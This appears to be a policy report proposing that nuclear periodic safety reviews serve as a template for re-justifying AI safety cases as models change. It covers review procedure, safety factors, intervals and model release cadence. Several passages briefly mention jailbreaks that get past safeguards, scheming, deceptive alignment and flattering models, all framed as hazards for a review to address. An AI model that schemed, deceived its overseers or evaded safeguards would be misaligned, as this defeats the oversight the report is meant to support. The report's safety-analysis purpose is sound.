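# Nuclear periodic safety review as a template for re-justifying evolving AI models

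## What a periodic safety review is and why it might suit AI models

A periodic safety review (PSR) is a comprehensive reassessment of an operating nuclear facility against current standards and knowledge, typically done every ten years. The plant's operator carries out the review, and the national nuclear regulator judges the result. These reviews exist because a plant runs for decades, but its permission to operate was based on what engineers knew and regulators required at the start.

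Developers of frontier AI models (general-purpose models that are among the most capable available) have a similar problem on a much shorter timescale. They test a model, conclude that it is safe enough to release, and then keep altering it or replace it within months. The nuclear industry has long experience of re-examining old safety conclusions, and parts of its procedure may apply to AI models.

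### Safety cases and licensing bases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. At a nuclear plant, the argument might start with the claim that operators can shut down and cool the reactor after an earthquake of a given strength. Narrower claims about pumps, pipework, power supplies and staff support that claim, and calculations, test records and inspection results support the narrower claims.

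*Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors from Great Britain's nuclear safety regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), says that an operator's safety case should identify all significant faults and hazards, with their likelihoods and consequences. It should also point out weaknesses in the design or in the case itself. The operator should use the analysis to set the limits and maintenance rules that staff follow when running the plant, so the safety case is a working document as well as a submission to the regulator.

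The licensing basis is the set of requirements, analyses and commitments on which permission to operate rests. It is broader than the safety case because it also includes the conditions the regulator attached to the licence and the commitments the operator made to obtain it. If an analysis in the safety case turns out to be wrong, the licence loses part of its justification.

Safety cases first formally appeared in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) connect their wider adoption with accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which people doubted that following fixed design rules was enough. They concede that few empirical studies show that safety cases work. Critics also object that a safety case can give false assurance, because an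 adequate one is very hard to write and just as hard to review. Most practitioners still consider safety cases effective.

In June 2026 ONR merged its separate guides on safety cases and PSRs into one. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), ONR said it wanted to return to practical documents that operators use, rather than documents they write mainly to satisfy the regulator. This drift into paperwork happened even in the country where the method began, so anyone who copies the method for AI should expect the same problem.

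### Why permission does not stay valid

A safety case that is sound when the operator signs it can be wrong ten years later. Steel grows brittle under radiation, and cable insulation cracks. Standards rise, so a regulator might now refuse a design it accepted thirty years ago. Knowledge also grows through research, better calculation methods and accidents at other plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes the international guidance on PSRs, adds less obvious causes in the draft of its next guide, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*. Homes or factories may be built near the site, experienced staff may leave, and managers may reorganise the company.

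Small changes that accumulate are harder to notice. Suppose that over eight years an operator installs a different pump, reroutes a cable and gives the night shift an extra task. An engineer checks each change against the safety case and finds it harmless, but nobody checks whether the night shift still has time to start the new pump by hand if the rerouted cable fails.

A PSR is supposed to close this gap. Plants already have routine reviews, and special ones after incidents. According to the background note to the draft guide, which the German reactor-safety organisation GRS publishes as *DS535*, these are not enough because each has a narrow focus and typically leaves out the combined effect of ageing, modifications, new standards and operating experience. The IAEA also worries that enough modifications can make the safety documentation hard to find or use.

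Re-justification means showing again, after time has passed or something has changed, that a safety case still holds or that its owner has repaired it. A periodic safety review (PSR) does this for a whole nuclear plant at once.

### What a review must establish, and who does it

The IAEA sets four objectives in its draft. By the end of a PSR the operator should have determined:

- whether the plant's equipment and arrangements are adequate and effective enough to keep it safe until the next review, or until it closes if that comes sooner;
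- how far the plant conforms to current safety standards and operating practices;
- which corrective actions are necessary, which safety improvements are reasonably practicable, and by when the operator will make them;
- how far the safety documentation, including the licensing basis, remains valid.

The review compares a plant with current standards, which may have changed since it was licensed. An operator might therefore show that the plant still meets every requirement of its original licence and yet finish the review with a list of shortfalls. The IAEA divides this large review into 14 subject areas, which it calls safety factors, to make it manageable.

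In Great Britain, the licence requires such reviews. Licence Condition 15(1), reproduced in ONR's guide for inspectors, *LC 15*, obliges the licensee to set up and follow an adequate process for reassessing its safety cases regularly and systematically. The condition doesn't specify an interval or a method. The licensee designs the process, and inspectors judge whether it is adequate. Under paragraph 15(4), the regulator can order a review and set its timing and subject, but ONR notes that it rarely uses such powers.

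The operator conducts the review because it is legally responsible for safety. ONR expects the operator to understand the assumptions in its own safety case and to have enough technical skill to act on contractors' work. WENRA, the association of western European nuclear regulators, also holds that the licensee should remain fully responsible for the PSR, while the regulator reviews the results. WENRA is wary of adding public participation to the regulator's review because this might change the purpose of a PSR.

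One worry is that the company making the first judgement has the most to lose from a bad answer. ONR addresses this partly by asking for independent challenge inside the company and a written record of how each decision was made. Every finding must also result in an approved plan of action. These checks work only if the regulator has the staff and knowledge to recognise a weak review, which will matter for AI as well.

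### How much improvement the law demands

British law requires an operator to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The operator does not have to bring an old plant up to every modern standard. ONR traces the duty to sections 2 and 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which apply to employers in general, and expects a nuclear operator to show in its safety case that it has complied. The duty continues for as long as the plant does. A safety measure that was impracticable in 1990 may be cheap now, so an operator can fall short of ALARP without having changed anything.

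Under that duty, an operator may refuse a safety measure only if its cost far exceeds its benefit, a test known as gross disproportion. If a second cooling line would cost slightly more than the harm it would avert, the operator must still install it, whereas ordinary cost-benefit reasoning would allow the operator to refuse. The test applies during a PSR whenever the comparison with modern standards reveals a shortfall. ONR wants the operator to rank shortfalls by their importance for safety and to set deadlines for every reasonably practicable fix. If the operator decides against a fix, it must give an ALARP justification for leaving the shortfall in place.

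### The international guidance since 2003

The IAEA credits "some States" with starting national reviews but doesn't name them. Its *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants* (2003) already described a comprehensive review, typically every ten years. The IAEA replaced this guide with a version twice as long, *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), which people in the field usually call by its series number, SSG-25.

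The IAEA is revising SSG-25, its 2013 guide, under the working number DS535. In 2013 it doubted that a PSR was the right way to find safety problems in a plant under decommissioning, but it now proposes recommendations for that stage. Member states had until 28 November 2025 to comment, according to the IAEA's *Draft standards posted for official comment by Member States*. GRS's *In Entwicklung befindliche Safety Standards* (2025), a status list from December 2025, still showed the draft at the comment stage, and ONR's 2026 guidance cites the 2013 guide. There is no sign that the IAEA has published the revision since, so SSG-25 appears to remain in force.

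### What changes in an AI model after release

Buhl and colleagues propose that AI developers write safety cases too. Before a major decision, such as releasing a model, the developer would set out why the system is safe enough in the setting where people will use it. An independent party would review the argument, and the board or a regulator would then use the reviewed argument to decide. The system would be presumed unsafe without a convincing argument that it is safe.

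Buhl and colleagues sketch such a case as an illustration and do not claim that it would be sound. The objective is to keep the probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The evidence includes tests for dangerous capabilities and reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* recorded in January 2025 that no frontier AI company had yet published a safety case. By April 2026, outside reviewers had published a critique of one from Google DeepMind.

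An AI model keeps changing after its release. The developer can retrain its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. It can rewrite the instructions that accompany every conversation, connect the model to tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and tighten, loosen or replace the safeguards that block dangerous requests. It can also give new users access, perhaps expanding from a few hundred testers to anyone with a free account.

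Buhl and colleagues want the developer to state in advance which changes, such as further training or wider access, the safety case already covers and which would require an updated one. Their sketch includes a safety margin that allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, and for gains from a limited amount of extra training. Once the margin runs out, the developer must prepare a new case.

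A safety case can also become invalid when the model has not changed. Someone may find a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards. Users may discover an ability that the developer's tests missed, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists among the reasons traditional safety-case logic is not enough for AI. Changes outside the model matter too. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) notes that the non-AI steps towards a harmful act can become easier. For example, if laboratory equipment gets cheaper, the same advice from the model may be more dangerous than it was at release.

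Nuclear operators seldom set out to remove the premises of their own safety cases, but AI developers do so in ordinary product work, which is another reason periodic review might suit AI models. Google DeepMind had argued that its model was incapable of scheming, that is, of pursuing hidden aims while deceiving the people who oversee it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that developers are trying to build several of the abilities whose absence the argument depends on. Awareness of its own situation, for instance, makes a model a better product but also more likely to scheme. The reviewers recommend asking the developer how long the case is valid and why, and they want the case to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

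None of these AI papers compares the causes of lapse with the nuclear ones, but rising standards, growing knowledge and accumulated modifications all have counterparts in AI. Ageing fits worst because model weights do not physically deteriorate. The evidence about a model does become outdated, however, since a test result describes one version facing the attacks known at the time. The licensing basis has only a loose equivalent, because a developer can usually release a model without an operating licence. The closest equivalent is the developer's own safety framework (its company-wide policy for managing severe risks), together with the test results it used to decide on release.

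### Nuclear comparisons in AI research

Writing on AI governance often borrows from the nuclear field. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history or practice. Many of them concern nuclear weapons: early attempts at international control, deterrence between rival powers, arms treaties, and the IAEA as a model for a world AI agency. A newer group, the one relevant to PSRs, looks at domestic nuclear safety regulation. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues borrow the principle that developers must demonstrate that their activities keep risk below a set threshold. Judge and colleagues argue for a single outside body with a clear mandate for oversight. Trout draws on nuclear liability law, and Ortega on incident reporting.

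Hatz also lists the standard objections to the analogy: AI is software, which inspectors cannot monitor as they monitor nuclear material; private companies dominate its development; experts disagree about its risks; and it is developing at a speed without nuclear precedent. She replies that a comparison can be useful without being close, because it supplies concepts, widens the range of policies that people will consider, and shows what will not work. This is a fair defence of the literature as a whole, but it is weaker as a defence of transferring a working procedure. For a PSR, the serious objection is speed, since a full review can last longer than the model it covers.

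Hatz does not include periodic re-review among the lessons from the work on domestic regulation, and there appears to be no direct proposal for a PSR of AI models elsewhere. The closest match is a short passage in which Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers update a safety case at regular intervals, in response to triggers such as a new jailbreak, or both. This report therefore builds a PSR for AI from nuclear practice and the proposals for AI safety cases.

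The IAEA accepts that some states prefer a continuous programme, which deals with new issues, events and standards as they arise, to a review every ten years. It says such a programme can achieve the same outcomes if the work is broad, frequent and rigorous enough, but the alternative must meet the objectives of a PSR. An AI version could replace the ten-year timetable with continuous review on the same terms.

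## What a review covers and who sets its scope

Several teams carry out a periodic safety review in parallel, each on a different part of the plant or organisation. Without coordination, they might use different editions of a standard or start from different data. The operator therefore writes a detailed plan for the review, called a basis document, and agrees it with the regulator before work begins.

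### The basis document

The IAEA recommends a basis document in three parts. In the general part, the operator sets out the scope of the review, the future period it will cover, the safety factors and the licensing basis at the start of the review. The operator also sets a cut-off date here and leaves any later standards and information to the next review. In the second part, the operator names the standards, input documents and method for each safety factor. The third part is a project plan with a timetable, responsibilities and arrangements for obtaining the regulator's agreement.

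The operator must also decide in advance how it will classify, rank and resolve the findings. An operator that chose its ranking method afterwards could pick one that made the most expensive problems look minor.

National regulations take priority, and the operator should also meet international standards as far as practicable. If a country has no adequate standard, the operator can use standards from the IAEA, the International Organization for Standardization or a recognised body in another country. The IAEA also asks operators to give special consideration to the standards of the country that supplied the technology. If the regulator once excused the plant from part of a code, the operator has to reassess that exemption.

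The review covers every facility under the operating licence, including on-site waste facilities and training simulators, as well as the operating organisation and its staff. At some older plants, operators doing a first review have found design documents that did not match the plant and gaps in the records of what its equipment was designed to withstand. The IAEA asks them to reconstruct a missing design basis before the review or early in it.

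In Great Britain, ONR leaves the scope and structure to the operator. ONR's *Periodic Safety Review (PSR)* (2022), which applied until June 2026, asked operators to define the scope before starting and share it with ONR for confirmation. The 2026 guide says only that ONR and the operator may discuss scope about two years before the operator submits the review, although ONR says it has not fundamentally changed the standards it expects. An operator that sets too narrow a scope may therefore find out only when inspectors read the finished review. ONR still tells inspectors to check that an operator's arrangements cover at least nine subjects, including changed standards, incidents, ageing, hazards, modifications and workers' radiation doses. It also wants an independent assessment of the scope.

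### The 14 safety factors

The IAEA sorts the safety factors into five groups:

- The plant: plant design, the actual condition of equipment and structures important to safety, equipment qualification, and ageing. Reviewers ask whether the hardware meets today's standards, works now and will keep working until the next review.
- Safety analysis: deterministic safety analysis, probabilistic safety assessment, and hazard analysis. Reviewers ask whether the calculations behind the safety case still describe the real plant and include everything that could plausibly go wrong.
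- Performance and feedback of experience: safety performance, and feedback of operating experience. Reviewers ask how safely the plant has run and whether its staff learn from events there and elsewhere.
- Management: organisation, management system and safety culture; operational limits and procedures; human factors; and emergency planning. Reviewers ask whether the people who run the plant have the leadership, rules, staffing and plans to keep it safe.
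- The environment: radiological impact on the environment. Reviewers ask whether the operator properly measures and controls what the plant releases in normal operation.

Equipment qualification is the evidence that a pump or sensor will work under accident conditions, such as intense heat or an earthquake. In a deterministic analysis, engineers assume that a particular fault has happened, such as a broken pipe, and calculate whether the plant can withstand it. In a probabilistic assessment, they estimate how often each chain of failures would occur and how much it adds to the overall risk.

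The IAEA's 2013 guide also has 14 factors in these five groups. GRS lists the sections on safety factors and the global assessment among those due for revision, and the IAEA is working through member states' comments on the draft, so details may still change. A review does not have to use 14 factors. The IAEA accepts other divisions if the operator can show that the review is still comprehensive, and ONR gives inspectors a list of only ten, with a single heading for "fault analysis".

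The factors also overlap heavily. Teams should do most of the work on safety performance and operating experience early, because the results are useful to the other teams. The team that reviews operating limits and procedures may need results from all 13 other factors. Dividing the review by factor makes the work manageable, but it makes it easier to miss a problem that falls between two teams.

### Strengths, deviations and the global assessment

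Reviewers record a finding as a strength where the plant's practice is equivalent to current good practice, and as a deviation where it falls short of current standards, fails to meet the licensing basis or conflicts with the plant's own documents. Even a pump that works properly can therefore lead to a deviation if staff run it differently from the written procedure.

The IAEA uses the word "strength" inconsistently. Elsewhere in the same draft, it means an area where the plant exceeds current standards. The difference matters because an operator may sometimes weigh a strength against a deviation. If merely meeting a standard counts as a strength, almost any plant will have many strengths to weigh against its deviations.

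The operator then decides what to do about each deviation. If it can find no reasonably practicable improvement, it records why and returns to the problem later, in case a solution has appeared. If it considers an improvement unnecessary, it records the reason and closes the matter. Otherwise it adds the improvement to its action plan. The operator must act at once on any immediate and significant risk.

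After the teams finish, an interdisciplinary group carries out a global assessment, which combines all the findings to judge whether the plant is fit to continue operating. The group should include people from the factor reviews and others who were independent of them. It looks for combined effects, gaps and overlaps that the separate teams could have missed.

In the plant described earlier, the operator had rerouted a cable and given the night shift an extra task. One team would review the cable under plant design and another the extra task under human factors, and each might reasonably accept what it found. Someone has to read both reports to ask whether the night shift could still start the pump by hand if the cable failed. The IAEA adds that several related deviations may point to a wider deficiency. Here, the deficiency might be that nobody at the plant checks the combined effect of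 changes.

A strength in one area can also make up for a weakness in another. In the IAEA's example, a plant has no automatic protection against a very unlikely, slowly developing fault, but staff with adequate procedures might be an acceptable substitute, temporarily or even permanently. This reasoning is easy to abuse, and ONR warns inspectors about operators who rely too heavily on administrative controls or probability estimates because they lack sound engineering evidence.

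The group also examines defence in depth, the principle that a plant should have several independent layers of protection so that no single failure can cause harm.

### Proportionate and shared reviews

The depth of a review should match the hazard. The IAEA lets reviewers check a sample of the less important operating procedures. A second review can concentrate on what has changed since the first, although the operator should still ask whether the earlier conclusions hold. After a plant closes and all the fuel has left the site, the review no longer needs a probabilistic assessment.

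Proportionality is a safety measure as well as a way to save money. ONR refers its inspectors to Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report on the Royal Air Force Nimrod crash that killed 14 people in Afghanistan. One of his criticisms was that poor safety cases give trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, so readers lose sight of the main dangers.

Some risks could affect several facilities on a site at once, so in its 2022 guide ONR suggested a site-wide review of matters such as shared electricity supplies, minimum staffing and external hazards. A company with several sites can also write a corporate review of its policies, culture and organisation. Each site's review then draws on the corporate one and examines how well the staff there put the policies into practice, since they may not follow even a good policy.

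Units of the same design and operation may share one generic review, even on different sites, but the IAEA allows this only for factors, or parts of factors, that are similar. Units on one site can share a review of emergency planning or environmental impact. Each unit still needs its own review of actual condition, ageing and safety performance, because reactors of the same design wear differently. An operator may also make an improvement in one lead unit first and apply the lessons to the others.

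### Translating the factors to an AI model

In its replies to comments on the draft, the IAEA (2025) said its guidance applies fully to large land-based water-cooled reactors, but only "with judgement" to reactors with other coolants. AI models are much further from the guidance's intended scope. No one appears to have published a translation of the 14 factors to AI, so the comparison in the table below is original, and the judgements in its last column are open to dispute.

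| Safety factor | Possible counterpart for an AI model | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Plant design | Training data, training methods and built-in safeguards, compared with current good practice | In altered form, because AI has few settled design standards |
| Actual condition | What the deployed model does now, with its present instructions, tools and safeguards | In altered form |
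| Equipment qualification | Evidence that filters, monitors and shutdown controls work under deliberate attack | In altered form |
| Ageing | Outdated evidence, new attack methods and new tools around unchanged weights | In altered form |
| Deterministic safety analysis | Tests that assume one safeguard has failed and check whether the others prevent harm | In altered form |
| Probabilistic safety assessment | Estimates of how likely the model is to cause severe harm | Poorly, because reliable failure rates are lacking |
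| Hazard analysis | A list of ways the model could cause severe harm or help someone else do so | Well as a method, but the list has no natural end |
| Safety performance | The developer's records of incidents, near misses and safeguard failures | Well |
| Operating experience | Lessons from incidents, jailbreaks and research at other developers | Well |
| Organisation and safety culture | Leadership, responsibilities and staff's freedom to raise concerns | Well |
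| Operational limits and procedures | Limits on users, tools and independent action, with instructions for staff | In altered form |
| Human factors | Workload and training of the people who monitor the model, and users' reliance on it | In altered form |
| Emergency planning | Plans to restrict or withdraw the model, warn others and work with the authorities | Well, unless the weights are public |
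| Radiological impact | Accumulated harm from ordinary use | Poorly, because there is no single quantity to measure |

The factors that carry over best concern people and information. An AI company can have unclear responsibilities or ignore a competitor's accident, just as a nuclear operator can. Emergency planning carries over when the developer runs the model on its own computers, because it can cut off access, but a developer that has published the weights cannot recall the copies.

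AI researchers disagree about how much organisational evidence should count. Hilton and colleagues imply that arguments about organisation and training culture are relevant only to systems with low capability. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a safety-science critique of AI safety cases, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan reply that a more capable and opaque system may have a greater need for a safe organisation around it. The nuclear guidance is closer to their view, since it makes organisation and safety culture a standard part of the review even at plants with extensive engineered protection.

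The "actual condition" of a plant means its corrosion, wear and maintenance records, which engineers check partly by inspecting the plant in person. The closest equivalent for a model is its current behaviour as users encounter it. Since the developer may have changed the tools and safeguards after the original tests, reviewers would have to test the model again with those now deployed.

AI reviewers would also have to deal with parts they cannot inspect, because nobody can yet read a large model's weights and predict everything it will do. When nuclear reviewers cannot reach a piece of equipment, they record the gap, assess how much the uncertainty matters for safety, and may use evidence from similar equipment elsewhere. AI reviewers could copy the first two steps, but evidence from a similar model would be weaker, because a small change in training can alter behaviour in ways that are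 hard to predict.

The IAEA includes obsolescence under ageing, so the concept can apply to AI models even though their weights do not deteriorate. A control system that still works perfectly can become obsolete because its manufacturer has stopped making spare parts. Similarly, an unchanged safeguard can become obsolete once attackers have learned to get past it. Physical deterioration is often more predictable, because engineers can measure it and estimate when to replace the material, whereas one published jailbreak can invalidate a test result without warning. A developer therefore cannot rely on an estimated lifetime for its evidence and needs to watch continuously for new attacks.

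AI developers may be tempted to leave the equivalent of plant design out of a review. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that most AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished model. A developer tests the model, finds no dangerous behaviour and concludes that it is safe. Aircraft makers test their engines against bird strikes, but their case for safety also rests on the engineering decisions they made throughout development. By this standard, a review of an AI model should also cover the choice of training data and methods. The paper also criticises a proposal for separate safety cases, such as one for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), because the stages affect one another. A global assessment would be one way to consider them together.

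The probabilistic factor is the hardest analytical factor to transfer to AI. Nuclear engineers can combine failure records for pumps and valves into an estimate for the plant. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* predicts that many quantitative methods will work poorly for frontier AI because the systems are not deterministic and much about them is uncertain. An AI developer could still estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but the estimate would depend far more on expert judgement. The IAEA already warns nuclear operators against basing decisions on numerical risk estimates alone, and this warning applies even more strongly to AI.

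Generic reviews may suit AI better than reactors. Every exact copy of a model has the same weights, so a developer could review the weights once for all copies. It could also roll out a new safeguard to a small group of users first, as a reactor operator starts with a lead unit. But a homework helper for schoolchildren and an agent that runs code on a company's servers might have little in common except their weights, so their instructions, tools, safeguards and users would need separate reviews. A corporate review could cover what the developer's products share, including its safety policies and incident reporting.

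### Hazards without a natural boundary

A nuclear power plant's main purpose is to produce electricity. Its designers know what normal operation looks like, and the harm at issue in a PSR comes from radiation. Reviewers can therefore work backwards from a release of radioactive material to the faults that might cause it. The IAEA gives them a starting list of 18 internal hazards, such as fire and falling loads, and 19 external ones, such as earthquakes and aircraft crashes. The list is never quite complete, since operators must add hazards specific to their sites and allow for climate change, but competent reviewers will largely agree on what belongs on it.

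A general-purpose AI model has no such limits. People use the same model to write software, ask about an illness, plan a holiday and draft a contract, and they find uses its developer never considered. Each use can go wrong in its own way. The harms share no physical cause that reviewers could work back from, so a review that tried to cover them all would never finish.

A central objection to present AI safety cases in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* is that it is unclear which hazards a case for frontier AI should cover. Safety engineers begin by defining the system and its setting, then identify hazards, which are potential sources of harm. Clymer and colleagues count harms that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, while Buhl and colleagues use a broader range. A model that flatters its users might cause psychological harm and amplify bias without meeting Clymer and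 colleagues' threshold for catastrophe.

The paper gives the example of a model that has learned a goal slightly different from the one its developer intended. This could count as a hazard from the start, or only once someone can foresee a certain number of deaths. That choice and who makes it determine what the developer tests and what a regulator can later hold the developer to.

One option is to limit the review to a few named catastrophic harms. The worked example in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* is limited in this way. Its main claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and the argument depends on controlling two hazardous events. One involves the model's capabilities relating to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. The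 example includes controls for both events during development, at deployment and afterwards.

Nuclear practice partly supports this reply. Operators may add security or environmental protection to their reviews, but ONR tells its inspectors to concentrate on nuclear safety. A PSR can therefore cover one kind of harm comprehensively without covering everything that might go wrong at the company.

A narrower scope, however, supports only a narrower conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* presents its two hazardous events as examples, so a developer that copied the argument as it stands would be claiming too much. Its model might be safe in both respects and still help someone disable a power grid. The developer could fairly claim to have controlled the two named dangers, but not to have ruled out catastrophe. It would also need to say which harms it had left out, because users and officials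 might otherwise mistake a limited review for a general judgment on safety.

If the developer alone draws up the list of harms, it has an incentive to omit those it cannot test for or would find expensive to prevent. The basis document could partly remedy this if the developer and an outside body used it to agree, before testing starts, on the named harms, the level of severity that counts, and how to add any harm discovered during the review. The outside body would also need the power to withhold its agreement.

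## How often reviews happen, how long they take and how fast AI models change

A nuclear operator spends about three years on a periodic safety review (PSR), from the first plan to the regulator's decision, and then relies on the conclusions for most of a decade. AI developers now replace their main models about every two months and withdraw them after just over a year. Whether a PSR could keep up with these changes depends on what it examines, because some things at an AI company last longer than its models.

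### Where the ten-year figure comes from

Under Article 8c of Directive 2014/87/Euratom, the EU (2014) requires member states to ensure that every licence holder reassesses the safety of its installation "at least every 10 years". The duty covers research reactors, enrichment plants and spent-fuel stores as well as power plants. Member states must also assess their own nuclear rules and regulators at least once every ten years and invite an international peer review.

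Western European regulators have agreed on the same minimum. WENRA (2021) includes it in its reference levels, a common set of safety requirements for existing reactors. Its members have formally committed to adopting these levels in their national rules, according to WENRA's *Status of Implementation of 2020 SRLs 1 January 2025* (2025). The IAEA can only recommend an interval, and its draft guide advises a first review about ten years after a plant starts operating and another every ten years until it stops.

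In Great Britain, the regulator, ONR, expects a review every ten years, but this interval is not set in statute. The site licence requires periodic reviews. In the guide it used until June 2026, ONR let the operator choose the dates as long as they were typically no more than ten years apart. An operator that wants a longer gap has to justify it, and ONR expects such cases to be exceptional. A new reactor's first review is due within ten years of the operator loading fuel.

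This difference in legal force could matter more for AI than for reactors. A regulator can revise an expectation in months, but a legislature may take years to change an interval set in law.

### Why ten years

The IAEA considers ten years an appropriate interval between reviews because it expects enough to change in that time. The changes it lists are largely the ways a safety case becomes outdated: ageing, accumulated modifications, new standards and knowledge, and changes to the staff, the company and the surroundings. It also lists new estimates of hazards such as flooding, growing operating experience, and changes in how the operator runs the plant.

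The IAEA does not estimate how quickly any of these changes occurs, and its list would support an interval of eight or twelve years almost as well as ten. Ten years looks like a convention that has worked tolerably in many countries.

The IAEA says the gap should not be much longer because important problems could go unnoticed and the operator could lose the knowledge its staff gained during the previous review. It gives no similar warning about short gaps, but the list implies one. Reviewers who returned to a reactor after a year would find little new operating experience and few visible signs of ageing, so the operator would learn very little from a great deal of effort.

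In the draft, the IAEA also advises against tying the review interval to refuelling or to "other fuel or core considerations", because the design, operation and ageing of the equipment still need review at intervals that suit the changes listed above. Some reactors run for unusually long periods between refuellings. In others, the operator periodically replaces the reactor core or a whole power module, which is a reactor together with its associated equipment. An operator might like to restart the ten-year clock whenever it installs a new module, but the control room could still contain thirty-year-old cables.

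If a plant has several identical modules, the IAEA prefers a single review of all operating modules, even if they started up years apart. Some modules then get their first review early. This is the closest nuclear guidance comes to the situation of an AI developer, which regularly introduces new models while keeping the same system of safeguards, staff and procedures.

### What moves the date

An operator may bring a review forward. ONR's examples include timing it to coincide with a major reactor inspection and responding to a known form of ageing, operating experience or a significant change in standards. The operator can also justify an early review if the facility's function changes, such as when decommissioning starts, or if a smaller interim review finds that some part of the plant is changing faster than expected.

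Sometimes a review shows that the operator cannot justify the next ten years of operation in full, perhaps because the plant is older than any the industry has experience of. The operator needs either a strategy for managing safety until the next review or a guaranteed shutdown date. ONR wants the strategy to show that continued operation is appropriate and to include monitoring, any necessary research and cautious contingency plans. ONR can also order an earlier review.

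An early review restarts the ten-year period only if it does everything a full review should do. A new safety case can also restart it. For example, an operator that has removed the last fuel from a reactor may rewrite its safety case for the work that follows. If the rewrite covers everything a PSR would have covered, ONR may accept it as a substitute, and the next review is due ten years after the operator formally adopts the new case. If such a change is due shortly after the ten years run out, ONR may agree to delay the review so that the operator can do the review and the rewrite together.

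In all these cases, the content of the work determines whether the review date resets. Under the same rule, an AI developer could claim that releasing a new model had reset its review date only if it had re-examined the safeguards, the organisation and the other subjects of a full review at the same time.

### From the plan to the last improvement

ONR's 2022 guide contains an indicative programme, which operators may vary after discussing it with the regulator. It counts from the date on which the operator submits the review:

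- Two years before submission, the operator has completed its plan and gives ONR a timetable. The two discuss the scope.
- One year before, the operator has identified the main areas that need improvement or more analysis and has started work on them. ONR warns it of any problems it anticipates.
- At submission, the operator presents the review and reports progress on the improvements.
- Nine months after, ONR gives the operator its findings.
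- One year after comes the decision date, when ONR confirms in writing its decision about future activities at the facility. The operator should by now have made the improvements that it identified itself.
- Fifteen to eighteen months after, ONR may publish a report on its assessment.
- Three years after, the operator confirms that it has finished all the remaining work, including what ONR asked for, unless they have agreed otherwise.

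The programme takes three years to reach a decision and five years in total to finish the improvements, which is half the interval between reviews. The IAEA wants the entire review to take no more than three years, and normally less for a plant's second and later reviews. This limit excludes the time spent making improvements afterwards, so the two timetables are close.

Depending on the hazard and how much has changed, ONR may assess a review in detail, send a team for a light inspection or do no assessment at all. Not every submission therefore takes it a full year. The operator should begin obvious improvements a year before submission, and an urgent problem may require it to stop operations. Much of a review's benefit can therefore come before ONR's decision. An AI developer could likewise benefit from a review that a regulator never finished assessing.

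### Cut-off dates

The cut-off date ensures that review teams working in parallel use the same edition of each standard. The IAEA also wants them to use the record of the plant's safety performance as it stood on that date.

In Britain, for example, ONR is revising its Safety Assessment Principles, which its inspectors use to judge safety cases. The Nuclear Industry Association (2026) reported that ONR would consult on the revision until 18 September and expected to publish the final version in December 2026. An operator with a cut-off date in November 2026 could use the old principles, but one with a cut-off date in January 2027 would probably have to use the new ones.

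This consistency delays the use of new standards. Suppose the cut-off falls when the operator completes its plan, two years before submission. A standard published the next day would fall outside that review. The next review's cut-off would come ten years later, and the regulator would decide on that review three years after its cut-off. The first PSR decision to take the new standard into account would therefore come thirteen years after the standard was published.

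Nuclear regulators do not let operators ignore new standards for that long. WENRA separately requires the licensee to update its safety analysis report, a central part of the licensing basis, in a timely manner when relevant requirements, standards or information appear. The cut-off date is tolerable because other procedures handle urgent new information between reviews. An AI developer that adopted a cut-off date without such procedures would be allowed to work with old information.

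### How quickly developers replace and retire models

OpenAI released nine main versions of its general-purpose models between 7 August 2025 and 17 November 2026, according to endoflife.date, a volunteer-maintained catalogue of software support dates. They were GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6, 6, 6.1 and 6.2, released an average of 58 days apart. The count excludes GPT-5.3, which came only in coding and chat variants, and specialised models for speech, images and security.

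Anthropic has moved at almost the same pace. The table in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest possible retirement date for each current model, which appears to be one year after release. For example, Anthropic's *Release notes* give 1 September 2026 as the release date of Claude Fable 5.1, and its earliest retirement date is 1 September 2027. Counting back one year from the dates in the table suggests that Anthropic released five versions of its Opus series between 5 February and 22 September 2026, an average of 57 days apart.

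After releasing a new version of a model, developers usually keep offering the old one for some time through an API, the interface that lets other companies build a model into their own software. The table below shows how long selected models remained the newest of their kind and when their developers retired or plan to retire them.

| Model | Released | Time until the next version | Retirement from the developer's API |
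|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | About 3 months | 5 August 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 97 days | 11 December 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 141 days | 30 November 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 29 days | 1 April 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 42 days | Not before 16 April 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 84 days | Not before 9 June 2027 |
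| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September 2026 | 7 days | None announced |

The four models with fixed retirement dates have lifetimes of 12 to 16 months. Earlier models could last longer. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 for about 22 months, from its version date of February 2024 until January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes such retirements to the cost and complexity of keeping old models publicly available.

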